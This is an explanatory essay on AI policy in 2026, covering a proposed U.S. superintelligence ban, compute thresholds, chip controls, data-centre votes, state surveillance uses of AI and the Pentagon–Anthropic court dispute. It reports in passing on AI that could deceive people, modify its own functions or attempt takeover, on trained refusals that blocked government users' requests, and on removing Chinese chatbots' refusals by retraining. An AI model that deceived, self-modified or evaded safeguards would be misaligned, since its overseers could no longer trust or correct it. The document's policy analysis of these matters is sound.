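After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or make it inoperable. People who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison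 for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, likens this penalty to those that already exist for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Sanders and Casar's definition is broader than Vinge's, because their summary also covers AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Language models already match people at many tasks, so a strict regulator might decide that the ban applied to products already on sale. Caleb Max, head of an association that lobbies for business-friendly AI laws, raised this objection in TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. He said that some executives could claim to have passed the threshold already, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice. The Standard describes the definition more narrowly, as AI that surpasses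 people in most fields, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how the department interpreted the definition.

The bill's other test is whether an AI could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government. The campaign group ControlAI praised this approach because lawmakers don't have to predict how such a system would work. But someone would still have to find out what the system could do without letting it attempt a takeover.

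Sanders and Casar would forbid any "person or entity" from building superintelligence, but they don't mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies in their summary. This gap matters, given Vinge's warning about tyranny.

### A threshold that has to keep falling

The bill's threshold would soon become too high if nobody lowered it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Schneider in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, a February 2025 interview, that the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability was falling roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^25 after about 20 months, and the pause would no longer cover it.

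To keep covering the same abilities, the department would have to divide the threshold by four every year. After five years the threshold would be about 10^22 operations, which ten of the chips in the earlier example could perform in a month.

Sanders and Casar at least let the department make these changes itself. A 2025 bill by the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required government testing of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Congress would have had to approve any new definition of those systems. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as a way for lawmakers to keep control of the threshold. Getting that approval would also have been slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes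 a day to say hello.

### Why the bill hasn't passed

In early November the bill was still in committee. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Democrats then did well in the midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants a pause and a ban at the top of her party's agenda. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. It would then need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

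President Trump is unlikely to sign Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was referring to superintelligence, although he seems to have thought the word was a better name for AI in general. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which is the strongest form of Vinge's first premise.

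*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain has a bill with the same aim. A British ban would reach Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but Google could move the work to California. Neither country's bill has delayed anything so far.

### The executive order

Trump's own policy relies on cooperation with developers. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which he signed on 2 June, tells agencies to set up a voluntary process in which developers can let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the government and developers would work together on cybersecurity testing.

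Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that decides which drugs Americans may buy. But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that nothing in the final text may authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer who ignores the process therefore breaks no rule, and the order gives the government no way to delay a model.

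The administration won't license AI to make it safe, but it has used other powers to restrict who can have it. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order limited who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from building better ones.

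### Amodei's speed limit

The heads of AI companies have asked for more regulation than the president wants. In September 2026 Amodei argued in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon backed him.

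In a second essay, on 30 November, he described what a law should contain. Common Dreams (2026) lists his main proposals:

- companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally;
- outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones;
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with much the same access as employees;
- companies would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors;
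- companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

He still rejects a pause. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as calling one "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

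The first reason repeats Vinge's 1993 argument about competition, but Amodei is more specific about who would develop the technology first. He opposes blocking it partly because he fears what authoritarian governments would do with it, a danger Vinge also warned about.

If the United States has to stay ahead of China, it can slow down only by the length of its lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Once they had used up that time, they could slow down further only if China also slowed down or fell further behind.

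In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger, especially if the question is whether China could push the frontier forward by itself. He also complains that Amodei hasn't said whether he would want a pause by every country. This is a fair complaint. Amodei's first reason would not apply to such a pause, but the other two would.

### How much the speed limit would slow

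Suppose a company builds a new model every six months and needs each one to build the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months and slow the pace by a quarter to a third. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

Even slowing down by a third might not be enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cutting that pace by a third would still leave it about a third faster than the year before. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI made a similar criticism, telling TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

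Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to case-by-case approval. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This objection applies to the proposal that the government block unsafe models, but it has less force against a waiting period, because a regulator can enforce a delay without understanding the model.

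Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI doubts Anthropic will support any of this in practice. He likes most of Amodei's ideas, but says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now says a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

Anthropic has at least delayed its own work. It put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next generation of models, from November until January at the earliest. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models. A six-week delay is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead that Amodei describes. No government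 required the delay. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models, so the delay may simply give a competitor time to catch up.

### An agreement with China

By December 2026, no treaty banned or paused the development of advanced AI. Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to seek such a treaty. Amodei's September essay proposed four levels of agreement with China, ranging from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause.

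The third level was a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, argues that this is a poor model because satellites can count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. The article suggests the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a better guide. That treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground tests, which they couldn't detect.

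An AI treaty on the same principle would limit chips and buildings, but states could do more with the same number as methods improved.

The article also describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that adds a gap in ability between the leader and the laggard to the two-player race. In some cases both sides pause, in others both race, and in one, called "Subversion", the leader is willing to pause but the laggard uses the time to overtake it. The article classes Amodei's proposal as a response to Subversion, because he wants export controls to keep China from exploiting a slowdown. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have that effect. This would make sharing evidence of AI accidents with Beijing more useful than Amodei's essay implies, since he spends three paragraphs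 on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data.

Neither government welcomed the September essay. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global decisions about the technology. China's suspicion is understandable, because the essay asked China to cooperate while also calling for restrictions on its chips, a flaw similar to one in Baruch's plan for the atom bomb.

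### What a shortage of chips can do

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls rely on a chokepoint, a production step controlled by so few suppliers that a state can restrict it. The machines that make the chips are a second chokepoint, and probably a better one. Smugglers can hide chips in luggage, but a country that can't get the machines will struggle to make its own advanced chips. Amodei wants to limit both, and backs three chip bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

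His estimate of falling costs gives a rough idea of how much such controls can achieve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, a country with a quarter of its rival's computing power reaches the same ability one year later. The same calculation for other shortages gives:

| Rival's advantage in computing power | Delay for the country with less |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months |
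| 4 times | 1 year |
| 10 times | 1.7 years |
| 100 times | 3.3 years |
| 1 million times | 10 years |

Delaying a rival by twenty years would require about a trillionfold advantage, which no export control could produce. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival but, on these assumptions, can't block it.

Smuggling matters less than people might expect, because doubling a country's computing power shortens the delay by six months, regardless of the starting point. This holds whether the increase comes from smuggled chips, rented chips, the country's own chips or relaxed rules. American chip policy reversed direction in 2025 and 2026, and a government that wanted to block a technology for decades would need much longer-lasting rules.

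The calculation leaves out several things. A Chinese company can shorten the delay by training its model on an American model's answers, a practice called distillation. A chip shortage could lengthen the delay by leaving fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. If AI does more of the research, the country with more chips may pull further ahead every year, and the table's figures would be much too low.

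Amodei's estimate that Chinese models trail by six to twelve months fits an American advantage of two to four times. It doesn't prove that the controls caused the lag, because Chinese companies might have been behind anyway. But more than two years after the controls began, he told Schneider that the Chinese company DeepSeek was perhaps joining the handful of companies able to train leading models. He called that a milestone and a concern, but insisted that people had overreacted to how cheap its model was.

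The controls also cannot stop AI everywhere, because they don't limit what American companies can build. Even if they work perfectly, they will only determine which country develops advanced AI first.

### Data centres on the ballot

American voters have done more than Congress to obstruct the AI industry. On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted on local measures about data centres. Early totals varied. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gave at least 33 results against the industry while counting continued, and a consulting firm quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counted 44. The most careful count is by the election reference site Ballotpedia. Its report, Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), says voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 contests, all except the one in Harwood,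 North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

In 27 of the 40, voters approved measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13, they presumably rejected proposals that favoured the industry, such as the advisory questions in Illinois (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests.

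Voters' reasons had little to do with superintelligence. Trapnell lists demand for water and electricity, noise, land use and strain on local grids. In Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, says people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University found that worries about electricity bills were much the same in cities, suburbs and farming areas. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group with an interest in the matter, estimates that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, the money did surprisingly little to change people's minds.

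A company can meet most of these objections without cutting back on AI training. It can pay for its own power plant, build somewhere quieter or choose a cooling system that uses less water. One county measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Ten years is a long time in AI development, but a company can avoid the ban by using less water or building in another county.

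Many of the measures are also weaker than the headlines suggested. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that several last only for a limited period, such as 180 days, and that state law often protects projects with existing approval, although Mother Jones wrote that voters had either banned data centres or halted all planned ones. The most common limit was a cap on electrical power, usually 25 megawatts. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, a 25-megawatt site can run about 18,000 chips, which could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about 16 days. A data centre within the cap could therefore still train a system large enough to fall under Sanders and Casar's pause.

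The votes have therefore mostly moved the work elsewhere, and perhaps delayed some of it. National Law Review reports that demand is still strong and that data centres that already have permission and power are becoming more valuable. The votes benefit established owners by making it harder for competitors to build.

Larger jurisdictions could have more effect. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national one in March 2026. His office's text of the bill, *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes Bill Gates's prediction that humans "won't be needed for most things". A national moratorium would hold back American companies until they found enough power and land abroad, and some would start looking immediately.

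### Drones over the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their second war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby explosion damaged the third, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

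Amazon divides each of its regions into zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, more than the design allowed for. Water from the fire suppression systems added to the damage from the drones. Several large banks, a delivery company and two payments firms reported disruption. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

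Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment. An Air Force contractor said that the more sensitive military work stays in the United States, though contractors' data might have been affected. The episode shows what force can do to a data centre, but in either case Iran was attacking an enemy's military support and gave no sign of wanting to stop AI.

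Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, more than six months after drones hit them, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The article describes this as a test of the region's multibillion-dollar ambitions. Investors may now want better air defences before they put expensive chips within range of Iran, or they may prefer to put them elsewhere.

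The attack supports the claim that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair. That claim is one part of the case for mutual assured AI malfunction, the proposed standoff in which states sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. The attack is weaker evidence about whether a state would dare to start the sabotage, because Iran was already under bombardment and the threat of retaliation had lost much of its force. A country at peace would have a great deal to lose by bombing an American company.

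The strikes also had no visible effect on the most advanced AI. Eight months later, METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Companies train leading models in more than one country, so if one site is destroyed, others can carry on. To stop them all by force, an attacker would have to destroy data centres in both the United States and China and keep destroying them as their owners rebuilt. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so such a campaign might well end in the kind of war that Vinge had in mind when he made his exception.

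## How governments use AI for surveillance and control today

Governments have put far more effort into using AI than into stopping it. It is hard to establish how they use it to watch people, because police forces rarely explain their tools and the companies that sell them tend to exaggerate. A contract can prove that an agency bought a tool without showing that the tool works. The best evidence comes from leaked files, sworn testimony and software that outsiders have reverse-engineered.

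Evidence of this kind is biased because journalists and judges can examine a police force in London more closely than one in Kashgar. Democracies may therefore look worse by comparison than they are. The known cases are also a minimum, since they exclude any programme that has stayed completely secret.

### Xinjiang's policing platform

For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police used in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. The app connected officers to a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The app prompted officers to record details such as a person's height, blood type and religious habits, and it listed 36 types of people for them to watch. It also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Police could visit people for using too much electricity or avoiding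 their own front door.

The computing was crude, and much of it seems to have consisted of simple rules, such as sending an officer to find out why a car's driver wasn't its registered owner. The platform's power came from the number of officers who acted on its alerts and the lack of any court that might have stopped them.

In a single week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a Chinese government document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Police sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. Probably no more than a few had planned any violence. But accuracy mattered little to the police, since the people they detained were the ones who suffered from a mistake.

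The app also scored officers on how well they completed their tasks, and their superiors could see the scores. An officer who ignored an alert would get a poor score, which made refusal harder to hide.

### Language models in Chinese censorship, policing and courts

Xinjiang's platform relied on officers to enter much of its data, whereas language models can process what people write directly. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a dataset that a researcher had found on an unsecured server. It contained 133,000 pieces of Chinese text and instructions for a language model to pick out the sensitive ones. The instructions gave priority to pollution, food safety scandals, financial fraud and labour disputes, as well as politics and the armed forces. One of the texts was a complaint about local police who extorted money from business owners.

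A list of banned words would miss many such complaints because they are written in ordinary words, but a model can detect the grievance. The dataset shows that somebody was preparing such a censor as recently as December 2024, the date of its latest entries, but not who was building it or whether it was ever used.

OpenAI found similar plans among its own users. In October 2025 it reported banning an account apparently linked to the Chinese government. The user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would have compared travel bookings with police records. OpenAI could not see whether anyone built the system, and it would have no record of a Chinese agency that used a Chinese model instead.

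*The Party's AI*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in December 2025, describes China's use of AI in online censorship, policing, courts and prisons. Much of its evidence comes from official announcements, procurement records and companies' descriptions of their products. These sources show what Chinese agencies want and are paying for, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the systems work, since officials who have bought an expensive system have good reason to call it a success.

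Judges in China's courts already use software to search for similar cases and draft rulings. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court instructed them to treat AI output as a reference only and to make every decision themselves. How much protection this offers depends on how often busy judges reject the drafts, and outsiders have no good figures on that. Judges may have to explain why they departed from a draft, but not why they accepted it. The drafts could also make rulings more consistent and limit local corruption, which is one of the government's stated reasons for using the software.

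### What Chinese chatbots must refuse

China also regulates what AI may tell its users. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce anything that incites people to subvert the state. A technical standard from February 2024 turned this into an examination. A developer had to:

- keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords;
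- write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and show that it refused at least 95% of a sample;
- write at least 500 questions that it should answer, and show that it refused no more than 5% of a sample.

The last requirement meant that a developer couldn't pass by making its chatbot silent about politics, because the questions a model had to answer included ones about China's political system, history and national heroes. The government wants people to get the approved answer, not a refusal. The Beijing students' lack of interest in uncensored news suggests that this could work well.

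A model that passes the examination can still answer forbidden questions. One that refuses 95% of them will answer 50,000 out of every million, so developers add keyword filters and can suspend users who keep asking. Many of the best Chinese models are also free to download, and someone who runs one on their own computer avoids the filters. They can also retrain the model to remove some of the refusals, though most people lack the skill to do this.

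### Exports

In September 2025 a group of journalists and human rights organisations published findings from more than 100,000 documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with ties to Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall. Geedge had sold versions of the firewall to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. A screenshot from Myanmar showed the system tracking 81 million connections at once.

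Geedge sold systems that inspected internet traffic, blocked banned services and linked users' traffic to individual subscribers. Most of this was not AI in the strict sense, but it would also supply the raw text that a language model needs, and adding a model later is far easier than rebuilding a country's network.

Companies outside China also supply this technology. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control*, also from September 2025, found American and French equipment in earlier or current versions of Pakistan's firewall. A separate Pakistani system for tapping phones used German technology, and Amnesty estimated that it could follow at least four million phones at a time, in a country of some 250 million people.

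### Russia and Iran

The evidence on Russia is unusually good because one target of its surveillance went to court. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on social media, identified him, and stopped him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

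The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated a protester's privacy and freedom of expression. Russia had neither confirmed nor plainly denied using facial recognition, and its law didn't require the police to record when they used the software. The judges inferred that the police had used it because they could find no other good explanation for how quickly the man had been identified. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases for a 2023 investigation and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. The ruling changed little, since Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022.

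Iran relies less on advanced technology and more on volunteers to enforce the compulsory headscarf. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that police and approved members of the public could use an app called Nazer to report a woman with uncovered hair in a car. They entered the car's number plate, the place and the time. The car's owner then received a text message warning that the police could impound the car if it happened again. The mission also reported drones over Tehran and facial recognition at the entrance to one of the city's universities.

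Large numbers of women in Tehran still leave their hair uncovered. Iran can detect many more breaches of its hijab law than it could a decade ago, but it can't impound every car without causing the kind of unrest it experienced in 2022. This is a useful correction to Stross's fear of perfect enforcement, because a government that can now detect breaches easily must still be willing to punish everyone it detects.

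### Immigration enforcement in the United States

American immigration officers use some of the same tools, under laws that give people more ways to object. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help officers choose whom to deport and to track who had left the country. The contract lists intended functions, so it provides little evidence of results.

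More is known about two tools that officers use on the street. The technology site 404 Media obtained a user guide for ELITE, a Palantir program that maps possible targets and scores how likely each is to live at a given address. An ICE officer testifying in Oregon compared it to Google Maps. The other tool, Mobile Fortify, lets an officer photograph someone's face and compare it with government databases. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used it more than 100,000 times.

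Nobody outside the government knows how often Mobile Fortify is wrong. In one case in Oregon, officers scanned the same woman twice and got two different names. One mistake doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows why an officer shouldn't treat a match as proof. Representative Bennie Thompson, a Democratic critic of the app, said ICE had told his staff in a private briefing that a match could outweigh even a birth certificate. There is firmer evidence, from an internal document that 404 Media published, that people could not refuse a scan and that the government would keep photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

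The larger change is in the databases' contents. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified records with one another. ICE then asked the Internal Revenue Service for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and received about 47,000 in August. In November, after ICE already had those addresses, federal judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly halted the arrangement, ruling that it probably broke the law on the confidentiality of tax returns.

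Other limits are looser. The Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but no federal statute specifically governs police use of facial recognition, and agencies can buy location records and other personal data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. When Congress wrote the Privacy Act in 1974, the amount of work needed to combine records from many agencies also helped protect people's privacy.

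AI is sometimes credited with work that people did. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to find foreign students who seemed to support Hamas and revoke their visas. At a trial that summer, an official testified that his analysts had reviewed about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a privately run website that profiles critics of Israel. That public list was enough to find the students, whatever AI contributed. In September Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

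### Face recognition by British police

Unlike most forces, London's Metropolitan Police publishes figures on its use of live facial recognition. Officers park a van in a busy street, and cameras compare each passing face with a watchlist of wanted people. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which the police counted ten as false. The operations led to 962 arrests.

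One false alert for every 315,000 or so faces is a far lower rate than the one in a thousand in the earlier example of a state searching for plotters. Much of the difference arises because the police set a high threshold for a match and keep the watchlist short, at up to around 16,000 faces. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the list, so with a list of a million, the same software would give about one false alert for every 5,000 faces scanned. A city that made ten million scans a day would then get about 2,000 false alerts a day.

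Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. This doesn't prove that the software is biased, because ten cases are too few and the police chose where to put the vans. Stronger evidence comes from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which tested the software that police use to search their national database of custody photographs and published the results in December 2025. At one low match threshold, the software produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white faces, 4% for Asian faces and 5.5% for black faces. Police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce this bias, but they lowered it again after forces complained that the share of searches giving a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

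The main legal limit on police use of live facial recognition in England and Wales comes from a case that Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought against South Wales Police. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had broken the law because its policy left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, but it did not forbid the technology. Police forces rewrote their policies and expanded its use, although Parliament had passed no law specifically to govern it. The government opened a consultation on such a law in December 2025. The European Union goes further, banning police from using live facial recognition in public except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack.

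A much worse government could use the same van by changing only the names on the watchlist, which a police force could do in an afternoon.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In the United States, the most direct argument over such limits has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects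 and attacks targets by itself.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions on the use of its AI model, Claude, and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

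The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. So the dispute was more about who had the right to decide than about any planned operation.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the government. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

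Lin pointed out that the threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. The second threat is the more serious limit on a supplier's ability to refuse, because it would force the company to hand over its product rather than just lose a customer. Hegseth never carried out the second threat, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a company to supply a model on terms it rejects, or to train a new one.

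Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had just described Anthropic in a memorandum as an unacceptable threat when he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract on the morning of 4 March, writing, "I think we are very close here."

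### The government's case

The Pentagon's best argument, which has little to do with sabotage, is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute was the only group to file a brief on the government's side in the appeal. Joel Thayer of the institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems and then keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

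Anthropic's flexibility made this worse in one respect. Michael declared that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is right, an officer facing an attack might have had to call the company for permission. A company with different views could use the same power to forbid the defence of an ally.

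The argument is less convincing on surveillance than on war. Elected officials can be trusted with "all lawful uses" only if the law sets sensible limits, and Amodei complained that the law had fallen behind. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who supports Anthropic in the case, blames Congress for failing to protect privacy by statute. He says this leaves Americans dependent on what a few executives and officials agree in private. Like Thayer, he does not want a company to settle the question.

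### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Congress had assigned appeals under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed harm to "a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

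Lin had temporarily blocked the government's other measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. She found it undisputed that once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic can't access it, change it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. Michael had complained in his memorandum of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that Trump and Hegseth had wanted to make a public example of a critic, which violates the First Amendment. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

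On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that news reports in the record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

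The two courts were applying different definitions of a supply chain risk:

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Who poses the risk** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **What they might do** | sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| **Why the government acted** | to punish public criticism | because Anthropic refused a contract term |
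| **Result** | designation and wider bans unlawful | exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain lawful |

The majority held that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive, so Anthropic manipulates Claude by shaping what Claude will do. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the other law, so the rulings are compatible on this point.

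Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect the government from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that is open about its restrictions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The breadth of the majority's definition is a problem because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could fit it. Lin had noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

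The rulings do conflict about motive. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had kept trying to buy more from it. Hegseth acted only when the negotiations failed. Lin interpreted the same events differently, because Anthropic's restrictions were also old and nobody had called them a security risk until the dispute became public.

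Each is partly right. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying Anthropic's products for non-military work. The D.C. Circuit, however, was reviewing only the narrower exclusion. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that Lin's injunction against the wider measures remains in force.

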